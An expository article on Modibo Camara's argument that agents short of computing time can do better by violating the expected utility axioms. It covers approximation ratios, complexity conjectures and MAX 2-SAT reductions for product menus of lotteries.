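# Rationality gaps: when an agent short of time does better by violating the expected utility axioms

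## The claim and the ideas it needs

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Under the theory, an agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, weights that number by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or how to choose means to given ends. The theory is based on four conditions on preference, called the expected utility axioms, and economists usually count an agent as rational if its choices satisfy them.

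A rationality gap opens when an agent short of time would do better, judged by its own objective, to violate the expected utility axioms. The economist Modibo Camara makes the formal argument in *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), which considers an agent that wants to maximise the expected value of some objective but has many decisions to make at once and limited time to compute. A rule of choice is measured by its approximation ratio, the share of the best available payoff that it can guarantee. For a large class of objectives, including the square root of total income, this ratio shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows for every fast rule that obeys the axioms. Some fast rules that break the axioms guarantee at least half of the best available payoff, however many decisions there are. The result about rules that obey the axioms depends on an unproved conjecture in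 computer science.

### Lotteries, menus and choice rules

In Camara's model, an outcome is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, one for each matter the agent has to decide, such as the income from each of n assets or the quantity of each of n goods. A lottery is a function that assigns an outcome to each possible value of a single random draw between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. For a coin toss, draws up to 0.5 could stand for heads and the rest for tails. All n components of a lottery depend on the same draw, so they can rise and fall together or offset each other, and much of the argument relies on this.

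A menu is a finite set of lotteries. A choice rule (economists call it a "choice correspondence") assigns to every menu the lottery or lotteries that the agent picks from it. If it assigns two, the agent is indifferent between them. The rule includes menus that the agent will never meet, because the axioms relate what an agent does in one situation to what it would do in another, and so do limits on computing time.

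### The axioms and their theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the axioms their classic form in 1944. The statement below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, which combines the first two axioms into one.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone violates it if they cannot choose between a job in Oslo and a job in Lisbon, and still cannot after the Oslo job adds a small bonus. If they had been indifferent, the bonus would have made them prefer Oslo. Transitivity requires that if P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R. A diner who prefers fish to pasta, pasta to soup and soup to fish violates it and has no best choice among the three.

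Independence requires that if P is at least as good as Q, then a gamble that yields P with probability p and R otherwise is at least as good as one that yields Q with probability p and R otherwise. A person who would rather go to a concert than a film should also prefer "concert on heads, stay at home on tails" to "film on heads, stay at home on tails", since the two gambles differ only on heads. The axiom places no condition on lotteries that the agent holds together. An investor can want two assets that do not fail at the same time without violating any axiom.

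Continuity, or the Archimedean axiom, requires that if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q. Most travellers satisfy it when they accept a tiny risk of missing a flight to save ten euros. A buyer violates it if she values the slightest gain in safety over any saving and looks at the price only to break ties. She prefers any chance of getting the safer product, however small, to the cheaper one. The greedy rule, one of the fast rules that secure half of the best payoff, also violates continuity.

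Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent prefers lottery P to lottery Q exactly when the expected value of u is higher under P. That expected value is V(P) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ under P. Conversely, any agent that maximises such a sum satisfies the axioms. The agent's choices between pairs of lotteries determine u except for its zero point and unit.

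Camara defines a choice rule as rational if there is a single continuous utility function u whose expected value the rule maximises on every menu. We call such a rule axiom-abiding, because calling it "rational" would prejudge whether the agent that follows it is choosing well.

### True objective and revealed utility

The utility function that the theorem guarantees need not be the one the agent cares about, so Camara distinguishes two functions. The true objective, ū, is what the agent wants to maximise in expectation, such as profit or pleasure. The revealed utility, u, is the function an observer could infer from the agent's choices, if one exists.

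An agent can satisfy the axioms and still do quite badly by her true objective. For example, an investor with two accounts, x₁ and x₂, might have the true objective √(x₁ + x₂), so that only the total matters, but choose as if maximising √x₁ + √x₂. Offered either 1 in the first account and nothing in the second, or 0.4 in each, she takes the second option, because 0.63 + 0.63 is more than 1. This gives her a total of 0.8 instead of 1, a fifth less money. Her choices are still complete, transitive, independent and continuous, so an observer who didn't know her aims would see nothing wrong with them.

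This definition of rationality is lenient, which strengthens Camara's conclusion. The more rules the definition admits, the more Camara has to prove to show that every fast one does badly. Several familiar rules of thumb count as rational, including satisficing (settling for an option that is good enough), provided that some utility function, however odd, fits them.

An agent that lacks the time to maximise ū then has two options. It can maximise some other function u exactly, which satisfies the axioms, or it can approximately maximise ū, using a rule that may not maximise any function.

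### Product menus and the fruit example

The trouble arises in product menus, where the agent makes n separate decisions, each from its own short list, and any combination of choices is allowed. For example, an insurer may have to accept or reject a contract from each of n clients. This is the running example in *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara 2020), the first draft of the argument. No budget links the decisions. A budget would make optimisation hard by itself, as in the knapsack problem, so leaving it out isolates the difficulty that comes from uncertainty. Without uncertainty, a product menu is easy for an agent that always prefers more to less, because it can take the largest amount on each list.

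In Camara's example, a shopper chooses between two lotteries for each kind of fruit. One gives her a unit of that fruit if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and the other does the reverse. The same coin toss decides every lottery. The fruit spoils so fast that she can eat only one unit, and she does not mind which. Her objective is therefore the largest of x₁, …, xₙ, the quantities of each fruit she receives, which equals 1 if she gets any fruit and 0 if she gets none.

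Suppose there are only apples and pears. If she picks heads for both, she gets two units on heads, one of which rots, and nothing on tails, for an expected payoff of 0.5. Tails for both is no better. If she hedges by picking heads for apples and tails for pears, she gets exactly one unit whichever way the coin falls, for a payoff of 1. Each lottery yields a unit half the time, so the two apple lotteries are equally good when considered alone, and so are the two pear lotteries. A shopper who makes each decision without regard to the others, which economists call narrow bracketing, is therefore indifferent each time and may well pick the same side of the coin for both fruits.

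With two fruits, anyone can check all four combinations. With k lotteries in each of n decisions, there are kⁿ combinations, so the number of steps an agent needs to check them all grows exponentially with n. Three hundred yes-or-no decisions give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by ninety zeros. The description of the menu stays short because it only has to list what is available in each decision. If the lotteries divide the range of the random draw into m intervals, the length of the description grows in proportion to n × m × k. For three hundred binary decisions and ten intervals, that is about 6,000 entries, which a computer can read almost instantly.

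The way a menu is described affects whether choosing from it counts as hard. If a menu listed all kⁿ combinations, checking each one would take time roughly proportional to the length of the list, which counts as quick by the usual standards of computer science. A description can also make a simple choice hard. Camara imagines a holding company that tells an investor that profits will be high if a certain travelling-salesman problem has a sufficiently short route. Even a yes-or-no offer is then hard to evaluate, but only because the facts are hidden in a puzzle. The model rules this out by describing menus in plain lists, so any remaining hardness comes from the choice itself.

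### What counts as fast

Camara models the agent as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical representation of an algorithm, which can be pictured as a program in any general-purpose language. The program reads the description of a menu and outputs a lottery from that menu. Its running time is the number of elementary steps it takes. A choice rule is tractable if some program computes it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the description's length l, such as l² or l⁵. A running time of 2ˡ, which doubles with every added character, grows too fast to qualify.

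Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, likens the difference between polynomial and exponential time to that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible such book. He admits that the line is crude, since an algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential but far quicker in practice than one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. He defends it partly because "polynomial" has matched "feasible" surprisingly often, and partly because the category is robust. A polynomial-time program that calls another one as a subroutine still runs in polynomial time, and details such as the number of memory tapes make no difference. The crudeness is safe for Camara's purpose because it makes the definition lenient. A rule that needs l¹⁰⁰ steps counts as tractable although nobody could ever run it, so the definition excludes only behaviour that is out of reach for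 everyone, from a child to an expert with a supercomputer.

Tractability is a property of a whole rule, not of a single choice. A program can store the best lottery for any one menu, or for every menu in a finite collection, and print it on request. But no program can store an answer for every menu of every length.

A more generous standard, weak tractability, requires a rule to run in polynomial time but lets the agent use notes prepared in advance, which computer scientists call advice. The agent knows how long the menu's description will be and can prepare for as long as it likes before seeing the menu. The notes can grow at most polynomially with the description length l, and the same notes must serve for every menu of that length. Camara has in mind an agent adapted to its surroundings, as when evolution has perhaps tuned the human brain for bundles of up to N goods because nobody encounters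 more. Using both standards strengthens the result, because even weakly tractable rules that obey the axioms do badly, while the rule that guarantees half needs no advice.

### Hard problems and three conjectures

Computer scientists usually show that a task has no fast solution by giving a reduction from a problem they already believe to be hard. A reduction quickly translates each instance of the hard problem into an instance of the new task, so that a solution to the new instance yields a solution to the original. In Camara's proofs, one translation turns a question about a logical formula into a product menu, the agent picks a lottery from the menu, and a second translation turns that lottery into an answer to the question. If an agent could always choose optimally and quickly, these steps would give a fast solution to a logic problem that is believed to be hard.

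The problem behind the conjectures is called 3-SAT. Given n variables, each true or false, and a list of three-part clauses such as "v₁ is true, or v₂ is false, or v₃ is true", the task is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause. Checking a proposed assignment is easy, but finding one that works seems to require something close to a search through all 2ⁿ possibilities. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a program can *check* in polynomial time, and P is the class of those it can *solve* in polynomial time. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that a fast program for 3-SAT would yield a fast program for every problem in NP. A problem with that property is called NP-hard.

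Camara draws on three conjectures, each stronger than the one before:

1. P ≠ NP: no program solves 3-SAT in polynomial time.
2. NP ⊄ P/poly: no program does so even with advice of polynomial size.
3. The non-uniform exponential time hypothesis: even with such advice, no program solves 3-SAT in subexponential time, which for n variables means 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n.

The main evidence for the first assumption is that nobody has found a fast solution to any of hundreds of problems of scientific and industrial importance, all of which would have one if the assumption were false. In a 2018 poll that Camara cites, 88 per cent of theoretical computer scientists believed it. If the second assumption were false, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of successively harder classes of problems built on NP, would partly collapse, which would surprise most specialists.

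The third conjecture is the most at risk of being refuted. In *Another AI Breakthrough*, the blogger twyman relays a second-hand claim that an AI system has found an algorithm for 3-SAT fast enough to refute the ordinary exponential time hypothesis, and that two of the reviewers are the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis in 1999. Twyman disclaims expertise and treats the claim as unsettled. If the algorithm is correct, the third conjecture is false along with the ordinary hypothesis, because a program given advice can ignore it and run the same algorithm.

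That would not close the rationality gap. Camara uses the third conjecture to describe exactly which axiom-abiding rules are tractable, but the second is enough to establish the gap. The 2020 draft derives the gap from P ≠ NP alone when the axiom-abiding rules treat all n decisions as interchangeable. P versus NP remains open. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a proof of its algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November 2026, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this result does not imply P ≠ NP. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that, according to Anthropic's own documentation, no human mathematician has checked its proof.

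### From Simon to Camara

People have worried about how much computation rational choice requires for about as long as the modern theory has existed. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon asked his colleagues to replace the perfect rationality of "economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computational capacities that organisms actually have, and two years later he named the idea bounded rationality. In 1967 Leonard Savage, who had extended expected utility to cases without given probabilities, noticed that a person who bets on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, and suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox.

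The tools for a sharper version came from computational complexity theory. In 1956 Kurt Gödel wrote to von Neumann to ask how quickly a machine could find a proof of a given length, a question that Aaronson identifies, slightly generalised, as P versus NP. Researchers applied such questions to the theory of choice only decades later, and their early findings differed. In 2011 Echenique, Golovin and Wierman showed that requiring tractability rules out almost nothing in classical consumer theory, because if any utility function explains a finite record of purchases, a tractable one does too. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, argued that maximising subjective expected utility is intractable in most situations.

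Intractability alone does not settle what an agent should do instead, and it is compatible with the view that the agent should stay as close to the axioms as time permits. Camara's contribution was to measure how much an agent loses by obeying them. He took the idea from auction theory, where Feng and Hartline had measured in 2018 how much a seller can lose by considering only auctions in which bidders report what the goods are worth to them. The June 2020 draft applies that comparison to choice and calls it the "rationalizability gap". It assumes that revealed utility always rises when an outcome improves. The November 2021 draft drops that assumption, restates the model in terms of lotteries and presents the result as a "choice trilemma" between obeying the axioms, computing fast and coming close to the best payoff. The paper appeared at the computer science and economics conference EC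 in 2022, and Camara's website lists it as a revise-and-resubmit at the *Journal of Political Economy*. *Tractable Choice*, Camara's short summary for computer scientists and economists, concludes from the trilemma that "alternative definitions of rationality are needed".

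## How the loss is measured

### The approximation ratio

The approximation ratio of a choice rule is the lowest share of the best available payoff that the rule earns on any product menu of a given size. For a rule c, a true objective ū and n decisions, Camara writes it as APXₙ(c), the largest number such that

APXₙ(c) ≤ E[ū(c(M))] / max E[ū(X)]

for every product menu M with n decisions. The numerator is the expected payoff of the lottery c(M) that the rule picks, and the denominator is the expected payoff of the best lottery X in the same menu.

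The shopper who picks heads for both apples and pears earns 0.5 when she could have earned 1, so the ratio of her rule for two decisions is at most 0.5. One bad menu is enough to show that a rule has a low ratio, but a proof that a rule guarantees half has to cover every menu.

The ratio compares values of the objective, which need not be amounts of money. The investor in the previous section, whose true objective was √(x₁ + x₂), ended up with 0.8 instead of 1. This was a loss of 20 per cent of the money but only about 11 per cent of the payoff, since √0.8 is about 0.89.

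### Where zero lies

Camara assumes that the true objective is never negative and that it equals zero when every component of the outcome is zero. If payoffs could be negative, the ratio would not make sense, because a rule that earned −2 when the best available was −1 would have a ratio of 2, as if it had done twice as well as possible. The second condition means that the objective is zero when the agent gets nothing from any of its n decisions, so the ratio measures gains over getting nothing.

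In the 2020 draft, where outcomes can include losses, Camara puts zero at the worst possible outcome instead. An insurer then gets credit for every loss it avoids, so it can score well while barely breaking even.

This dependence on zero is awkward because expected utility has no natural zero. Adding 9 to an objective raises the expected value of every lottery by 9, so the agent's ranking of lotteries stays the same, but the ratio changes. An agent that earns 0.2 when it could have earned 1 gets 20 per cent of the best payoff. After we add 9 to both figures, it gets 9.2 out of 10, or 92 per cent, and even an agent that earned nothing would get 90 per cent. The agent's preferences don't determine which of these figures is right, so someone has to decide which outcome counts as zero.

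*Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026), a review of research on auctions, describes this as a standard critique of performance ratios. Hartline replies that in his applications zero naturally represents the status quo, such as no sale or no revenue. This also seems reasonable for Camara's investor, whose status quo is no income from any of the n assets. It is less convincing for someone deciding where to live and what to study, who has no obvious way of getting "nothing".

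Once we have fixed zero, the ratio of two payoffs doesn't depend on the choice of units. Doubling every payoff, for example, doubles the difference between two payoffs but doesn't change their ratio. This is why *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) compares payoffs only by ratios.

Another measure does not depend on where zero is set. It divides the shortfall from the best payoff by the difference between the best and worst payoffs on the menu, and adding a constant to every payoff changes neither number. *On Load Shedding in Complex Event Processing* (2013) describes this measure as common in numerical optimisation. But it depends on the worst option, which the agent may never have considered. The shopper who picks heads for both fruits gets the worst payoff on her menu, 0.5, so her loss is 1, the maximum. If the menu also included a worthless combination, her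 loss would fall to one half, although she would eat the same fruit.

### Two definitions of the gap

Camara defines the gap in two ways in the 2020 draft. The simple version is the best approximation ratio of any tractable rule divided by the best ratio of any tractable rule that obeys the axioms. If the first is 50 per cent and the second is 5 per cent, the gap is 10. A gap of 1 means that obeying the axioms does not lower the best guarantee a tractable rule can give.

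One could object that this ratio ranks rules only by their worst menus. An axiom-abiding rule might earn 90 per cent of the best payoff on every menu except one, where it earns 10 per cent, while a rival earns 50 per cent on every menu. The rival has the higher ratio, but an agent that expects to meet ordinary menus would be foolish to switch to it.

The stricter definition avoids this objection by comparing each axiom-abiding rule only with tractable rules that do at least as well on every menu. For each axiom-abiding rule, we divide the best ratio among these competitors by the rule's own ratio. The gap is the greatest lower bound of these quotients. In the example, the rule that always earns 50 per cent no longer qualifies as a competitor, but a rule that earns 90 per cent on the ordinary menus and 50 per cent on the bad one does. An agent that cares only about its payoff has no reason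 not to switch to such a rule, whatever menus it expects to meet.

The two definitions give the same number if the objective is quick to evaluate. In that case, a program can run any fast rule alongside the fast axiom-abiding rule and keep the better lottery. The combined rule is still fast, keeps the first rule's guarantee, and does at least as well as the axiom-abiding rule everywhere. The stricter definition therefore makes the gap more persuasive without making it smaller.

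Both definitions have a problem with the order in which we choose n and the rule. If we fix n at 100 first, we can pick a rule designed for exactly 100 decisions, such as one that maximises

u(x) = √(x₁ + … + x₁₀₀) + x₁₀₁ + x₁₀₂ + …

This rule obeys the axioms. It also counts as tractable, because it never has to consider more than 100 decisions together, even though nobody could check 2¹⁰⁰ combinations in practice. (The 2020 draft lists a similar function, with a logarithm in place of the square root, among its tractable examples.) If the true objective is the square root of total income, the rule is exactly optimal on every menu with 100 decisions. We can do the same for any other n, so either definition, read literally, gives a gap of 1 at every size.

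The gap reappears if we choose the rule first and then let n grow, because the rule above ignores how decisions beyond the hundredth interact, and its guarantee shrinks as more of them arrive. The gap also reappears if the axiom-abiding rule has to treat all decisions as interchangeable, since it can't treat the first hundred differently.

The main theorem of the 2021 draft uses the safe order, fixing one axiom-abiding rule and then considering its ratio as n tends to infinity. This draft no longer defines a gap, but Camara keeps the stricter comparison as Corollary 3. For suitable objectives and every tractable rule that obeys the axioms, there is another tractable rule that weakly dominates it and guarantees at least half of the best payoff. One rule weakly dominates another if it does at least as well on every product menu and strictly better on at least one. Camara argues that any measure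 of approximate optimality should respect weak dominance, and uses the approximation ratio only to show in what sense the dominating rule is strictly better.

### The revelation gap

Camara modelled this comparison on the "revelation gap", which Feng and Hartline (2018) introduced for auctions in *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design (Prior-independent Auctions for Budgeted Agents)*. Economists who design auctions usually consider only truthful ones, in which bidders do best by reporting what the item is worth to them. The revelation principle seems to justify this, because a truthful auction can reproduce whatever outcome bidders would reach in another auction. It collects their reports, works out how each would have bid in the other auction, and applies that auction's rules to those bids.

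How people bid depends on what they believe about their rivals. An auctioneer who doesn't know the distribution of bidders' values can't work out the bids, so considering only truthful auctions may give worse results.

Feng and Hartline measured this loss for a single item and bidders who all have the same budget. The aim was to maximise welfare, meaning the item's value to whoever gets it. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins and everyone pays their own bid. For a broad class of distributions of bidders' values, this auction achieves the highest possible welfare even though the auctioneer knows nothing about the distribution. But when two bidders have a budget of 1 each and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 5.5, an auction that is truthful for every distribution achieves at most 99 per cent of the best welfare. The clinching auction, which is truthful, guarantees at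 least 1/e, or about 37 per cent. Feng and Hartline therefore put the gap, expressed as a ratio, between 1.013 and e, or about 2.72.

In Camara's argument, the agent's lack of time corresponds to the auctioneer's lack of information. An agent with unlimited time loses nothing by obeying the axioms, because it can maximise its true objective. Obeying them makes an agent worse off only when it can't do that.

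Camara's 2021 draft describes the loss in choice as larger than the revelation gap that Feng and Hartline found. Hartline's review now includes an equally extreme example from auction theory. A buyer and a seller want to trade one item, and a coin toss determines which of them names a take-it-or-leave-it price. This guarantees half of the gains from trade that the best mechanism could achieve if its designer knew the distribution. No truthful mechanism that avoids a deficit guarantees any positive share. Hartline measures the gap as the fraction of the best guarantee that is lost under truthfulness, which here is 1, the maximum. On the same scale, the loss from obeying the axioms tends to 1 as the number of decisions grows.

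### Regret and averages

Absolute regret is the best available payoff minus the payoff the agent earned. Its clear advantage over the ratio is that adding a constant to the objective doesn't change it. But it equals 1 both when the agent gets 99 instead of 100 and when it gets 0 instead of 1, so a total loss can look minor on a menu where all the payoffs are small.

Hartline illustrates the difference with a seller who has one item and one potential buyer. The seller knows only that the buyer values the item at between 1 and some upper limit. The table applies Hartline's formulas to an upper limit of 100. Each row shows the pricing policy that does best by one standard.

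| The policy maximises or minimises | Lowest revenue | Lowest share of best revenue | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Guaranteed revenue (maximises) | 1 | 1% | 99 |
| Guaranteed share (maximises) | 0.18 | 18% | 82 |
| Regret (minimises) | 0 | 0% | 37 |

Under the policy with the lowest regret, the seller never charges less than about 37 and so earns nothing from a buyer who would pay 30. Under the policy with the highest guaranteed revenue, the seller always charges 1, even to a buyer who would pay 100. To guarantee the highest share of the buyer's value, the seller draws the price at random from a distribution that earns 18 per cent of that value on average, whatever the value is.

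Guaranteed payoff would be useless in Camara's model, because some menus contain only lotteries that pay nothing, and every rule earns zero on them. Hartline counts the ratio as 1 in such cases. The ratio works at every scale, but it doesn't show the size of the loss, since earning 50 out of 100 gives the same ratio as earning 0.5 out of 1.

*Procurement without Priors* (2025) explains that all three standards come from one calculation, in which we subtract λ times the best payoff from the payoff earned and look at the worst case. Setting λ to 0 gives the guaranteed payoff, and setting it to 1 gives regret with a minus sign. The best guaranteed ratio is the value of λ at which the best achievable worst case is zero. For example, a rule guarantees half of the best payoff if its payoff minus half of the best payoff is never negative.

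To measure how well a rule usually does by averaging over menus, we would first need to know how often the agent meets each menu, because the answer could change completely with those frequencies. We would also have to decide what to average. If an agent earns nothing on a menu worth 1 and everything on a menu worth 99, its average share is 50 per cent, but it earns 99 per cent of the total available.

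Averages can also hide rare but severe losses. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara imagines an algorithm that finds the best option within a minute for 99 per cent of inputs but needs a year for the rest. An agent short of time could stop the algorithm after a minute and settle for a worse option if it has no answer yet. Even if the agent earned nothing on the unsolved inputs, its average share would be 99 per cent when all inputs are equally likely, but its approximation ratio would be zero. Whether such an agent should worry about the remaining 1 per cent is part of the dispute over worst-case analysis. Camara points out that its choices still don't meet the standard definition of rationality, which requires the best option every time.

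### Distance from the axioms

How much an agent loses is a separate question from how far its behaviour departs from the axioms. Chambers and Echenique (2025) study departures from the axioms in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*. They relax the axioms by a small amount, ε, and ask whether the resulting behaviour still resembles expected utility maximisation.

Under the independence axiom, an agent that is indifferent between lotteries P and Q stays indifferent when we mix each of them with a third lottery R in the same proportions. Chambers and Echenique allow the probabilities of P and Q in the two mixtures to differ by less than ε. They prove that if preferences satisfy this weaker condition and are complete, transitive and continuous, an expected utility function lies close to a function that represents the agent's preferences. With both functions on a scale from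 0 to 1, the difference is always less than ε times the square of the number of possible prizes. For three prizes and an ε of 0.02, the bound is 0.18.

The motivating example is a version of the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. This violates the independence axiom, since the second pair of gambles is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. In a standard psychological model, raising the 25 per cent to 27 per cent is enough to reverse the second preference. The violation looks serious if we check only whether the axiom holds, but quite small if we measure it by the change in probability needed to remove it.

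*The Limit of Rationality in Choice Modeling* also measures distance from a rational model, by how closely the best-fitting mix of preference rankings reproduces customers' observed choices. Neither measure shows how well people do by their own objectives. Both functions in Chambers and Echenique's theorem describe the agent's behaviour, and the theorem doesn't include the agent's true objective.

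An agent can therefore be at distance zero from the axioms and still lose almost everything, as happens with the fast axiom-abiding rules in Camara's theorem. Chambers and Echenique's result assumes continuity, so it doesn't cover the greedy rule. Where it does apply, it guarantees only that a nearby expected utility function exists, and an agent short of time may be unable to maximise that function.

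## Why many objectives cannot be maximised in time

Three hundred yes-or-no decisions give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, but this number alone does not make a choice hard. An agent that cares only about its expected total income can find the best combination with 300 short comparisons, by taking the lottery with the highest average on each list. To show that an objective is hard to maximise, we have to rule out every such shortcut, including those nobody has thought of yet.

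A budget can make an objective hard to maximise. Bossaerts and colleagues describe a shopper who chooses among subsets of ten goods and can afford only some of them. She has to check 1,024 subsets against her budget, and ranking them could take more than 102 million comparisons. Product menus have no budget, so they don't require this check.

The agent can also easily evaluate any one combination by computing the objective in each interval of the random draw, multiplying by the interval's length and adding up the results. If a menu listed only two or three complete lotteries, the agent could evaluate them all and quickly pick the best, as long as its objective was easy to compute. On a product menu, the agent has to find the best combination without evaluating them all, and for many objectives this is NP-hard.

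### MAX 2-SAT

Camara's proof starts from MAX 2-SAT, a problem related to 3-SAT. Each clause has two parts instead of three, as in "v₁ is true, or v₂ is false". The task is to choose values for the variables so that as many clauses as possible are true.

Deciding whether *all* the clauses can hold is easy when each has only two parts. The clause "v₁ or v₂" means that if v₁ is false, v₂ must be true, so a program can follow such implications from clause to clause and look for a contradiction. But if the clauses can't all hold, the program must choose which to give up, and the implications help much less with that choice. Garey and colleagues showed in 1976 that no program solves MAX 2-SAT in polynomial time unless P = NP.

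The standard proof that MAX 2-SAT is hard replaces each three-part clause of a 3-SAT formula with ten shorter clauses, adding one new variable each time. If the original clause holds, some value of the new variable makes seven of the ten hold, but if it fails, at most six can. A formula with m clauses is therefore satisfiable exactly when 7m of the 10m shorter clauses can hold together, so a fast program for MAX 2-SAT would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

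### When only the largest component counts

For the fruit shopper's objective, max(x₁, …, xₙ), Camara turns a list of m clauses into a product menu as follows:

1. Divide the random draw into m equal slices, one for each clause.
2. For each variable, offer a choice between a "true" lottery and a "false" lottery.
3. Let the "true" lottery for a variable pay 1 in the slice of every clause that the value "true" would satisfy, and 0 elsewhere. Let the "false" lottery do the same for the value "false".

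Picking one lottery for each variable now amounts to choosing a value for each variable. In the slice that belongs to a clause, some lottery pays 1 exactly when some part of the clause holds. The largest component is therefore 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. Since all the slices are equally likely,

E[max(X₁, …, Xₙ)] = (number of clauses that hold) / m.

One example has the four clauses "v₁ or v₂", "not-v₁ or v₂", "v₁ or not-v₂" and "not-v₁ or not-v₂". Across the four slices, the "true" lottery for v₁ pays 1, 0, 1, 0 and the "false" lottery pays 0, 1, 0, 1. For v₂, "true" pays 1, 1, 0, 0 and "false" pays 0, 0, 1, 1. The table shows the larger of the two payments in each slice.

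| Choice for v₁ and v₂ | v₁ or v₂ | not-v₁ or v₂ | v₁ or not-v₂ | not-v₁ or not-v₂ | Expected payoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| true, true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| true, false | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| false, true | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |
| false, false | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

Every assignment breaks exactly one clause, so the best payoff is 3/4 and the agent may choose any of the four assignments. If we remove the last clause and divide the draw into three equal slices, setting both variables to "true" satisfies every clause and gives a payoff of 1. The other three assignments each break one clause and give 2/3, so a maximising agent has to find the one that satisfies every clause.

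The apples and pears example is a small case of this construction. If "true" stands for picking heads, the heads half of the draw is the slice for "v₁ or v₂" and the tails half is the slice for "not-v₁ or not-v₂". Hedging satisfies both clauses, while picking heads for both fruits satisfies only the first.

The menu stays short enough to write down quickly. For 300 variables and 1,000 clauses, it contains 600,000 payments. An agent that always chose optimally from such menus in polynomial time would therefore solve MAX 2-SAT in polynomial time too, which is impossible unless P = NP.

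### When the total is squared

Camara's next example is the objective (x₁ + x₂ + …)². An agent with this objective likes risk. It values a guaranteed total of 1 at 1, but a coin toss between totals of 2 and 0 at half of 4, which is 2.

The construction fails when the agent likes risk in this way. A clause with two true parts is worth 4 in its slice, while a clause with one true part is worth only 1, although both clauses hold. On the apples-and-pears menu, hedging is worth 1 and picking heads for both fruits is worth 2. The agent picks heads for both and satisfies one clause when it could have satisfied two, so its choice no longer solves MAX 2-SAT.

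In the 2020 draft, Camara compares the problem to a logic with three values, where a clause with one true part is neither quite true nor quite false. To fix this, Camara splits each clause's slice into three equal sub-slices, one for each way the clause can hold (both parts true, only the first true, or only the second true). In each sub-slice, a lottery pays if the value it stands for fits that pattern. For the clause "v₁ or v₂", the "true" lottery for v₁ pays in the "both" and "only first" sub-slices, and the "false" lottery pays in the "only second" sub-slice. The payment is 1 in the two "only" sub-slices and a smaller amount, γ, in the "both" sub-slice.

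The table gives the squared total in each sub-slice. A clause with only its second part true has the same average as one with only its first part true.

| True parts of the clause | "Both" sub-slice | "Only first" sub-slice | "Only second" sub-slice | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both | 4γ² | 1 | 1 | (4γ² + 2)/3 |
| Only the first | γ² | 4 | 0 | (γ² + 4)/3 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

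If γ were 1, a clause with two true parts would still pay more than a clause with one, 2 against 5/3. Lowering γ reduces the first figure faster than the second. They are equal when 4γ² + 2 = γ² + 4, which gives γ = √(2/3), or about 0.816. Every clause that holds is then worth 14/9 and every clause that fails is worth 6/9, so

expected payoff = 2/3 + 8/9 × (share of clauses that hold).

With the new payments, an agent that maximises the expected square of its total also maximises the number of clauses that hold. Hedging between apples and pears is worth about 1.56, compared with about 1.11 for picking the same side for both, so the agent hedges.

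√(2/3) has infinitely many decimals, but a menu can contain only finitely many characters, so the number must be rounded. Rounding makes clauses with two true parts yield slightly more or less than clauses with one. This is harmless as long as the differences, added up over all the clauses, are smaller than the loss from breaking a single clause. The number of digits needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of clauses, and 0.8165 is close enough for 100,000 clauses.

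### Every other symmetric objective

These reductions cover only two objectives, but Camara extends the result to all symmetric objectives that are not additively separable. An objective is symmetric if swapping any two components leaves its value unchanged, as when an investor doesn't care which asset her income comes from. It is additively separable if it is a sum of terms, one for each decision, such as √x₁ + √x₂ + ….

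Lemma 1 provides a test. A symmetric function u is additively separable exactly when

u(a, a, x₃, …) + u(b, b, x₃, …) = u(a, b, x₃, …) + u(b, a, x₃, …)

for all amounts a and b and all values of the other components. One direction is immediate. If u is the sum f(x₁) + f(x₂) + …, each side contains f(a) twice and f(b) twice. For the other direction, symmetry makes the two terms on the right equal, so u(a, b, x₃, …) is the average of u(a, a, x₃, …) and u(b, b, x₃, …). That average is a term that depends on a plus a term that depends on b, which means that the two components contribute separately. The same argument applies to every other pair.

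If we halve both sides of the equation, the left is the expected payoff of a coin toss between (a, a) and (b, b), and the right is the expected payoff of one between (a, b) and (b, a). In both gambles, each component is equally likely to be a or b. The gambles differ only in whether the components move together or in opposite directions, so the equation holds when the agent is indifferent between them.

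The table applies the test with a = 0, b = 1 and all other components at zero.

| Objective | Left side (moving together) | Right side (moving in opposite directions) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Square of the total | 4 | 2 |
| Largest component | 1 | 2 |
| Square root of the total | 1.41 | 2 |
| Sum of square roots | 2 | 2 |

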